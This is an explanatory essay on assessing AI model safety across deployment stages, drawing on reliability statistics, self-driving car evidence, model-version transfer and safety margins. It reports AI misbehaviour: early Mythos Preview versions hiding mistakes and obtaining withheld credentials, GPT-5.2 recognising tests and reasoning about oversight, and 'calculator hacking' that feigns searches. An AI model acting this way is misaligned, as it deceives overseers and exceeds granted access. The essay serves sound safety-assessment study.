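A system without the flaw never causes the mishap, so the chance that a system ever causes it is at most the chance that it has the flaw, which is 1 − P. For one unchanged system, this limit holds whatever the number and size of the deployment stages.

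*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that confidence in the software of new airliners grows in a similar way. An aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas a successful type makes 100 million or more flights over its life. The tests cannot support confidence in all of those flights, but they can support confidence in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months are safe, they support confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet.

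Suppose P is 0.92 and each step adds five times as many flights as the type has already made. Seven steps take the total from 1,000 flights to more than 100 million. Each step has a worst-case risk of about 5%, and seven independent risks of that size would combine to 30%. But the combined risk of these steps cannot exceed 1 − P, or 8%. Each 5% is calculated for the flaw that is most dangerous at that step, and no single flaw can be the most dangerous at all seven.

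Safe operation extends the horizon, but the worst-case risk over an unlimited future stays at 1 − P, the prior doubt about the system. This is because a flaw can be rare enough to leave no trace in the record and still cause a mishap eventually. A system with 8% prior doubt therefore cannot run indefinitely under a 2% ceiling on total risk. Even if its record came from trials where a failure could do no harm, the next stage could last at most slightly less time than that record, and the worst-case risk of a stage that long would use up the whole 2%.

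Before the first stage there is no record, so the horizon is zero. In the worst case, a flaw causes a mishap on the first trip, so the risk of that trip is 1 − P. With P = 0.92, a first stage on public roads would fail the 95% standard. The developer needs a higher P, good evidence that even a flawed system would rarely fail, or a record from trials that cannot cause the harm, such as trials on a closed track.

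Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for P. A company may have made a series of similar products that turned out to be free of dangerous faults, or its checks may have caught a known, high share of faults in the past. Neither source is secure. The earlier products may have had faults that never came to light, and the new product may differ from them in some important way. Expensive and carefully checked systems have also gone into service with serious faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Machine learning makes P harder to support, because it undermines the mature methods engineers use to verify conventional software.

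A small doubt about a safety claim can add far more risk than the claim allows for. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini imagine an assessor who is 99% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight is at most one in a billion. If that claim is wrong, the assessor assumes the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. The upper limit on the risk of the next flight is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% doubt, so tightening the claim to one in a trillion would hardly change the result. This suggests that, before a first release, an AI developer would often reduce risk more by looking for flaws in the safety argument than by refining the estimate that assumes the argument is right.

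### Harms too rare for a record

Without prior confidence that a system is safe, its operating record is the only evidence for deploying it further. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to provide enough evidence. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars were exactly as dangerous, their chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)^n, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. Covering that distance without a death would therefore support 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do so.

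This number follows from a general rule that ruling out a given rate with 95% confidence takes a mishap-free record of about three divided by that rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to rule out that rate. But if some deaths do occur, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

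Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, calls the 400-year figure silly because it assumes such a small fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list post, Jones (2025) calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but those cars would be on the road before anyone knew their death rate, and the evidence was supposed to justify putting them there.

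Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's conclusion also requires that no deaths occurred and that the system and its use stayed the same throughout. Waymo claims that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and injuries are common enough to compare. At the company's current pace of 50 million miles a quarter, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), driving 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

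Prior confidence reduces the miles needed, but not by enough. According to Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target still needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that they meet it. Confidence bootstrapping avoids this obstacle by assessing safety over a shorter period. A regulator granting permits in steps may only need to know whether the next few months are likely to pass without a mishap, and a short record can support that judgment.

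For the most severe harms from AI, a record of safe operation is of little use on its own. Stuart Russell's proposed limit on the risk of losing control, one in 100 million per year, would take about 300 million years of safe operation to support this way. Developers can instead count near misses, such as attempts to get round a restriction, which happen more often than disasters and so provide evidence sooner. Bishop and colleagues would also prefer to count potential accidents, but note that assessors may have to use serious ones because those are what people report and log. Near misses help only if they reliably indicate the harm itself, because a disaster with no warning signs could follow a record with no near misses.

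### When the model applies

Bishop and colleagues think their method is well suited to vehicles that do simple, well-understood work in controlled places. For cars sold to the public, they recommend it only for the early period of use. A frontier AI model is more like these cars, since it is complex, meets unpredictable situations and changes often.

The limit on lifetime risk holds only if there is a real chance that the system has no dangerous flaw at all. That is plausible for a simple safety device, such as one that brakes when a sensor detects an obstacle, but much less plausible for a large neural network. The assessor can instead state a probability that mishaps are extremely rare, but then total risk keeps growing with use. Suppose an assessor is 92% confident that an AI model causes a specified harm in at most one use in a billion. With no operating record yet, the worst-case risk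 over 10 million uses is about 9%, close to the assessor's initial 8% doubt. Over a billion uses it is 66%, because even a model that just meets the claim will probably cause the harm at least once.

Operation alone does not solve this problem. Even after a billion uses without a mishap, the worst-case calculation would still use a failure rate of one in a billion for a good model. To support a lower rate, the developer has to keep testing and verifying the system while people use it.

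Future uses must also resemble past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter safety, and a single test car cannot sample every region where a later fleet will operate. In an exchange quoted by Jones, Strigini agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. With AI misuse, the change can be deliberate. Attackers search for requests that earlier users never tried, so a million ordinary conversations are weak evidence of how the model will respond to a determined attacker.

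The system must also stay the same, unless the developer can show that a change did not make it less safe. Bishop and colleagues expect the basic model to hold for public cars only over short periods between upgrades. If a developer updates its AI model every few weeks, the horizon for each version may extend well past the date the next version replaces it.

A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it proves that q is not zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is reasonable, because engineers would normally withdraw a product that was supposed to be free of dangerous faults, then find and repair the cause. The repaired product would need a new value of P. But an early mishap does not prove that a system is unacceptable. A car that meets a standard of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres still has a 10% chance of one in its first 10 million. The method cannot distinguish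 this bad luck from a dangerous car, and Bishop and colleagues call this one of the most urgent gaps to fill.

### Missed mishaps and incomplete records

All of these calculations assume that someone notices every mishap. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a program that passes 4,602 tests without a failure. The result supports 99% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but only if the tests are representative of real use and the testers recognise every failure.

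Poor detection shortens the horizon in proportion. If monitoring catches only one mishap in ten, a clean record of length T is about as much evidence as a perfectly monitored record a tenth as long. With k = 5, the developer has earned a further T/2 of operation instead of 5T. If monitoring never detects some kind of mishap, even a very long clean record does nothing to justify further exposure to it. This is a serious concern for AI systems that may hide their mistakes, as early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview occasionally tried to do.

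Even when someone notices a failure, the log may not contain enough detail about it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned action or overrides it. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing real danger. In their example, the assessor is initially 90% confident that the two kinds of error together occur in at most about one in ten billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a looser limit.

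Whether the log distinguishes the two kinds of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but then it matters a great deal. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. Restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions if the log records which kind of error it was, and about 1,000 times fewer if it records only that an error occurred. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor practically never makes one of the two kinds of error, no number of further correct decisions is enough once the kind is known, though the calculated requirement is still finite when the kind is unknown.

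Knowing less about an error leads to a more optimistic conclusion because an error of unknown kind might be one that a good monitor occasionally makes. If the log shows that the monitor missed a real danger, a sceptic can argue that it is probably not a good monitor, since a good one would almost never do that. When the kind is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of errors and using the lowest resulting confidence. Their figures are illustrative and assume that every label in the log is correct, so they do not apply directly to real vehicles. The same problem would arise with the classifiers that protect Fable 5, which can block a harmless request or let a harmful one through. A log that did not distinguish between these errors would be a poor basis for deciding whether to continue after an incident.

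Salako and Muhammad also examined the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor allows some chance that they are linked, a growing clean record raises worst-case confidence at first but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without failure could have occurred because conditions stayed easy, which would make it weak evidence of how the monitor will perform in difficult ones. A developer would therefore learn more from a shorter record that deliberately includes difficult conditions than from a longer one collected in a single easy setting.

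## Carrying evidence over to a new model or setting

A safe record applies to the system that produced it. An 8% prior doubt about one model caps its lifetime risk at 8%, but its successor brings a new doubt. If each of five successive models has an independent 8% chance of a flaw that could cause the specified harm, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. The risk of harm may be lower, because a developer may retire a flawed model before it does harm, but an 8% limit on each model still allows a total risk as high as 34%. To keep the total for five models within a 2% ceiling, the developer would need a prior doubt of only about 0.4% for each.

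Successive models are rarely independent, because a developer reuses data, methods and staff. If either all five models have the same flaw or none does, the total chance that something goes wrong in the series stays at 8%. If about half of the doubt concerns a shared flaw and the rest concerns flaws specific to each model, the total is 22%. Both figures are lower than they would be for independent models, but a developer that discovers a shared flaw cannot escape it by going back to the previous model.

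A shared safeguard can lower the total risk much further. Suppose one monitoring system guards all five models, with a 90% chance of stopping every harm they would cause and a 10% chance of stopping none. Harm then requires both a flawed model and a defective monitor, so the total falls from 34% to 3.4%. This assumes the monitor works as well with the fifth model as with the first. Bishop and colleagues warn that nobody can estimate how effective a self-driving car's safety monitor is without considering the particular car. The same is likely true of AI, because a stronger model may fail in ways the monitor's designers never saw.

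### How much an old record is worth

One response to a change is to discard the old evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021), from the US research organisation MITRE, warns that a self-driving car's earlier miles may no longer indicate its safety after a software update. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) argues that the IEC rule is too strict. Small changes can make a reliable system much worse but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less than it was before the change.

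Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much less. The assessor states a probability, φ (phi), that the new system fails no more often than the old one. The calculation then finds the lowest confidence in the new system consistent with φ and the assessor's other stated beliefs, as in the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier.

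Their example starts with the self-driving car mentioned earlier. Its 69 million miles without a death, combined with strong prior confidence in its design, support 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then releases a new version. If φ is 1, the new version needs no miles of its own to reach the same confidence. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million miles, and if φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million.

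The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed. This seems perverse, but the assessor had good reasons to trust the old version's design and has said only that the new one is probably no worse. In the worst case, the assessor's belief is divided among three possibilities, shown here for φ = 0.99:

| Possibility | Initial probability | Effect of a clean record for the old version |
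|---|---|---|
| Both versions are very safe | 89% | becomes more likely at first |
| Both versions just miss the target | 10% | becomes less likely |
| The old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target | 1% | becomes more likely |

The old record cannot count against the last possibility, because an almost perfect car would have had a clean record anyway. A very long clean record makes that possibility more likely. If the new version has not driven at all, 500 million clean miles by the old one support almost 99% confidence in the new one, but 50 billion clean miles support only about 28%. Salako and colleagues expect the objection that experience would not support such a belief, and reply that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out.

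A stronger claim does rule it out. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, assume that the new system is no worse with probability φ whatever the old system's true failure rate. They call this *unconditional improvement*. More old evidence then never lowers confidence, but its benefit still levels off. Let p be the failure rate that the new system must not exceed, ε (epsilon) the lower rate that its designers aimed for, and n the number of uses the new system has completed without failure. As the old record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence that the new system meets its target approaches

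φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the new system has no record yet, n is zero and the expression equals φ. An assessor therefore cannot be more than φ confident in the new system, however long the old one ran safely, because that record can prove only that the old system was safe, not whether the change made things worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) compares the value of old and new evidence using the example of a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive in summer, when 9% of traffic scenarios are difficult instead of 14%. The example sets φ at 0.9 and requires the car to fail in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the car meets this target is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free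 winter scenarios. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

Further winter driving adds little because it does not reduce the 10% doubt about the change of season. The car is the same in both seasons, so the result does not yet cover software updates, which the researchers plan to study next.

### When the new version is more capable

Salako and colleagues describe several changes that justify a high φ, such as repairing known defects, adding an independent safety monitor, or moving a system from a harsh test environment to a milder one. The assessor can estimate φ from how often similar changes have made matters worse in the past. Anthropic made this kind of change in July 2026, when it restored access to Fable 5 with an extra classifier in front of the same model. The addition was unlikely to make misuse easier.

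A more capable model may not be as safe as the one it replaces. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues similarly note that an update meant to improve a vehicle's performance need not improve its safety. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX to show how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong. Earlier versions of the 737 had flown for decades, but software that Boeing added to the new version repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down before two crashes that killed 346 people.

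For some harms from AI, φ may be below one half. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview carried a higher risk from misalignment than its earlier models. If φ were 0.4, an endless clean record for the earlier models would support only 40% confidence in the new one, even under unconditional improvement. An old model's record may also be good partly because the model was unable to do some harmful things, such as write a working exploit.

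The setting also usually gets harder from one phase to the next. A car company can test in harder conditions first, such as winter before a summer launch, but an AI developer typically starts with its own staff, moves on to chosen partners and ends with strangers, some of whom want to cause harm.

An assessor who cannot claim the new system is no worse than the old one might still be able to claim it is at most ten times worse. Each clean use of the old system would then count for at least a tenth of a clean use of the new one, subject to any doubt about the claim. This could work for ordinary mistakes, which both models make. It fails for an ability the old model lacked, because the old model's rate of harm from that ability was zero, and ten times zero is still zero.

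A developer would need a separate φ for each harm it wants to bound, because a single φ for the whole model would hide differences between harms. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of them in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

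Abilities can also appear between tests because training continues, users discover better prompts, or the developer connects the model to new tools. A test result covers only the version of the model and the tools that were tested. A developer can leave a margin for growth between tests, but an ability that appears suddenly may exceed it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The developer can avoid some of these problems by testing the new model directly. But the results still have to carry over from the test setting to real use. If the model can tell the two apart, it may behave well only in the test.

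Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, but the researchers' graders judged that such reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in these tests than in simulations of everyday use.

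Even a modest chance that a flawed model would recognise tests and behave well during them limits what the tests can prove. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 8% chance that a model is flawed, and runs tests that would expose a flawed model 99% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is flawed falls below 0.1%. Now suppose a flawed model has a one in four chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout. After a pass, the chance that the model is flawed is still 2.2%, and no number of further tests of the same kind can bring it below 2.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the general point that a software assessor can use a run without failures only after finding other evidence against the pessimistic explanations for it. For AI, that evidence could come from tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary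 work.

### Forecasting the next stage from the present one

Even tests that a model does not recognise may be too small to reveal rare behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from a small number of test queries to the much larger number in use. The method estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour, even for queries that produced none when first tried. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and the increase follows a regular pattern.

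The method converts each of the ten highest probabilities in the test, P, into a score, −log(−log P). Among the most dangerous queries, this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The line then predicts a success rate of about one in 180 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 49 for the worst of 100,000.

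Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on models from Anthropic, using automatically written requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the probability about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning, but a developer that uses one in a risk budget has to allow for a tenfold error.

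The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the test queries, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular services handle billions of queries a day. The method therefore suits growth in one model's use better than a move to new users or a new model.

Measuring the chance that one query produces a harmful answer can take many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number by sampling answers from an unsafe version of the model and correcting for how much more likely that version was to give them. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those answers, the original gives one about once in 10,000 attempts.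 The method matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Small changes in wording could alter the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, so a developer needs to measure many versions of a request.

Angell and colleagues' results also show how a small test can mislead someone estimating φ. They put 313 harmful requests to several openly available models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, with harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

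Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast how a new model would behave. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

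The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. In the cases that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. GPT-5.2 showed far fewer signs of recognising a test in the simulated conversations than in those tests. In the simulation, all three measures of this awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

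A simpler forecast, which assumed that every kind of misbehaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in the previous model, did surprisingly well. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no more accurate on average. It was more useful for the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, and was closer for 8 of them. An earlier model's record can therefore be a good guide to common faults in a closely related model, but it is least reliable when the new model differs most.

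The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to technical differences between the simulation and the real service, and calculate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without them. They also found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. However, the behaviour was fairly common, and they looked for it in hindsight.

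Simulation is harder when a model acts on other systems, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' replies. They gave it the original transcripts, copies of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

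A simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss the rarest harms, such as a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results do not show that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly, since old conversations may never prompt the model to use the new ability.

All of these methods need a finished model. Before training one, a developer can train smaller versions and extrapolate, much as OpenAI used the smaller versions of GPT-2 to judge the larger ones. Average skill at predicting text usually improves smoothly with size, but a specific dangerous ability may not. If every small version scores close to zero on a test of that ability, the developer has no trend to extend.

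### Evidence that survives the change

Evidence transfers best if the test was harsher than the next stage will be. Salako and colleagues show why with a simple sum. Let tᵢ be the share of uses that belong to type i, and qᵢ the chance that a use of this type causes a failure:

overall chance of failure per use = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ

Suppose a skilled attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and an ordinary request causes harm once in a million. If half of the test cases are attacks, the failure rate in testing is about one in 2,000. If only 1% of real requests are attacks, the failure rate in real use is about one in 91,000. The test overstates the risk as long as attacks are more dangerous than ordinary requests and more common in the test than in real use, so the tester can know this without knowing how often either kind of request causes harm.

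This argument requires that attacks in real use be no more likely to succeed than those in the test. The testers should therefore be stronger than any real attacker during that stage, with more time, better knowledge of the safeguards and an equally strong reason to succeed. Anthropic's trial of its cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7, a weaker model, could not give attackers an equally strong reason to succeed. Even a harsh test leaves some doubt, because the testers may have misjudged which attacks are most dangerous.

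Claims that do not depend on the model's good behaviour also transfer well. Zhao and colleagues point to simple safety systems in cars, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional methods even if machine learning does the driving. A comparable claim about an AI model is that its account has no permission to delete files. If this is true, it holds for the next model too, whatever that model tries to do. But a more capable model may find a way around such a restriction, as early versions of Mythos Preview did when they obtained login credentials that Anthropic had withheld. The developer therefore has to test each restriction against people or models at least as skilled as the new model.

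Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, recommends looking for a *backup claim* that would hold even if the main safety claim failed. This can limit how much doubt about the main claim adds to the estimated risk. Suppose the main claim is that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in 10 million, but an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that this is wrong, in which case the figure could be one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000. If separate facts show that the chance would be at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim were wrong, the overall risk falls to about one in 100,000. For an AI system, the main claim might be that the model has no harmful aims, and the backup claim that its restrictions and monitoring would stop it if it did. The developer would need to reassess the aims of a new model, but could keep the backup claim if the restrictions and monitoring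 are unchanged and have held against attackers at least as capable as the new model.

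## Safety margins: step size, buffers and waiting periods

If restrictions have held against attackers of one skill level, that is little evidence that they will hold against more skilled attackers. So before moving to a stronger model, a developer needs a safety margin between what its models can do and what it knows its safeguards can handle. In the 2025 essay *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "safety range" for the capabilities that people can develop safely. Safety research widens this range, risk evaluation shows how close the strongest models are to its edge, and restraint in developing capabilities keeps them inside it.

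A developer needs a safety margin because it doesn't know exactly how risky its system is or where the limit of acceptable risk lies, and it learns of changes late. With perfect information it could operate right up to the limit, but without it the margin has to be large enough to cover both the uncertainty and the delay.

### What uses up the margin

Models improve between tests, and the last result may have been just below the limit, so a developer that tests every three months has to leave a margin for three months of improvement.

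Tests are also inaccurate. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or may overrate a safeguard because nobody tried hard enough to break it. Either error makes the margin look larger than it is.

Delays in finding and acting on problems use up the rest of the safety margin. Anthropic's staff, for example, saw the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview only after its first tests. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours in June, but took 19 days to bring it back with a better safeguard. A developer that plans to withdraw a faulty model can manage with a smaller margin than one that plans to repair it while people keep using it.

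A simple rule adds these up, measuring capability in months of progress at some past pace:

margin needed = v(t + d) + e

Here v is the current speed of progress compared with that pace, t is the number of months between tests, d is the number of months needed to notice a problem and respond, and e is the largest likely error in the tests, also in months of progress. If progress continues at the old pace, tests are three months apart, noticing and responding to a problem takes one month, and the test error is two months, the developer needs a margin of six months.

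Faster progress requires a larger margin or more frequent tests. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. At that speed, the same developer needs a ten-month margin. If it has only six months, it must test every month instead of every three. METR would not be surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and at 3 times, a developer with a six-month margin would have to test every ten days.

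The rule also limits the size of a step. Suppose the safeguards can handle models up to eight months of progress ahead of the current one, measured at the old pace. Error and delay take up three of those months, so the next model may be at most five months ahead.

Adding together the worst case for each item is reasonable, even though they will not usually coincide, because haste can contribute to all of them. A company in a hurry improves its models faster, gives testers less time and may be slower to stop when something looks wrong.

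### A rule from finance

The sizing rule assumes steady growth. Constant-proportion portfolio insurance, a method that fund managers have used since the 1980s, shows what happens when change comes in jumps. The manager wants to keep a portfolio above a fixed floor while still investing part of it in risky assets such as shares. The difference between the portfolio's value and the floor is the *cushion*, and the manager keeps the risky part at a fixed multiple, m, of the cushion:

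exposure = m × (value − floor)

Suppose a portfolio is worth 100, the floor is 90 and m is 5. The cushion is 10, so the manager puts 50 into shares and keeps 50 in safe assets. If shares fall 10%, the portfolio loses 5 and the cushion shrinks to 5. The manager then sells shares until only 25 remain. Leaving aside interest and trading costs, if shares lose a fraction L of their value before the manager can adjust, the cushion changes as follows:

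new cushion = old cushion × (1 − mL)

The cushion stays above zero as long as L is below 1/m, which is 20% when m is 5. Three falls of 10%, with an adjustment after each, reduce the cushion from 10 to 1.25, so the portfolio stays above its floor. A single fall of 27.1%, which is the same total decline, takes the portfolio down to about 86.5, well below the floor. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 20.5%. A fund with m = 5 that could not trade during that day would have ended it just below its floor.

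For AI, the cushion can represent the amount of harm a stage can still cause without exceeding its limit. Suppose a developer can tolerate ten further serious incidents and believes that, at worst, a newly acquired ability would cause one per 1,000 sessions until staff restricted access. The multiple m is then 1,000, and the developer can permit 10,000 sessions in the time staff need to react. That allows 10,000 sessions a day if staff need a day, or 240,000 a day if they need an hour.

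A sudden jump in capability is like a market crash between two trades. If the new ability causes an incident in one session out of 100, the developer should expect 100 incidents before anyone can react, however carefully it would have reduced access afterwards. It should therefore base m on the largest jump that could plausibly occur before it can respond, because average growth is a poor guide to such jumps. A small m reduces the benefits of the stage.

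The analogy fails in three ways. An investor can calculate the cushion from market prices, but a developer has to estimate it. If the estimate is twice the true cushion, exposure is also twice what it should be, and with m = 5 a sudden 10% loss is enough to break the floor. An investor can also usually reduce exposure by selling, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights cannot reduce it at all. Finally, a fund that ends slightly below its floor has lost only slightly too much, but a single failure of an AI safeguard could cause most of the harm that the limit was meant to prevent.

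When shares rise, the method's cushion grows and the manager buys more of them. A developer should also not copy this response to good results, because a safe stage does not restore the risk budget it used. Better safeguards can justify more exposure, because they reduce the harm each session might cause.

### Margins in company policy and EU rules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a numerical safety margin in *effective compute*, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, and aimed to set the tests to give a warning while the dangerous level was still a sixfold increase away.

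In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level in one test and then grows fourfold before the next. Because the dangerous level is six times the warning level, this leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover both errors in the tests and the time needed to respond. If the model was already at 1.5 times the warning level and the tests did not detect it, it would be at the dangerous level by the next test.

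Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, when it rewrote the policy to be more flexible. The buffer was hard to apply because nobody could reliably predict how well a model with six times the effective compute would do on a test of, for example, bioweapons knowledge. Anthropic instead asked staff to forecast informally whether further training would improve test results before the next full round. It kept the fourfold increase as one trigger for full testing and lengthened the regular testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

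Outsiders could at least have asked whether Anthropic had kept to its factor of six. It is much harder for them to tell whether an informal forecast leaves a large enough safety margin, even though the forecast may well be more accurate than a fixed factor that nobody can translate into test scores.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a safety margin without giving a number. When signatories decide whether a model's systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) are acceptable, they must include an appropriate margin. It must account for improvements in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment and the possibility that someone gets round the safeguards. The Code mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration, which is a sensible basis for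 estimating e. A developer whose earlier tests missed two months' worth of ability should assume that the next ones may miss as much.

### Waiting as a margin

A developer can also gain a margin by waiting. In the sizing rule, a wait can lower the speed of progress, v, and it gives testers time to reduce the error, e. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a legal waiting period for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. During the wait, a company could not use such a model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

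The proposal aims to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their successors, and those build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks models cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days. During the wait, it can't use the new model for research on making future models more capable, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it can still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei described the company's steps as experiments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

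#### How much time a wait buys

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated waits of 60 and 14 days with the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model in turn. They are still modest because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas the simulated 60-day rule provides about a third of a year.

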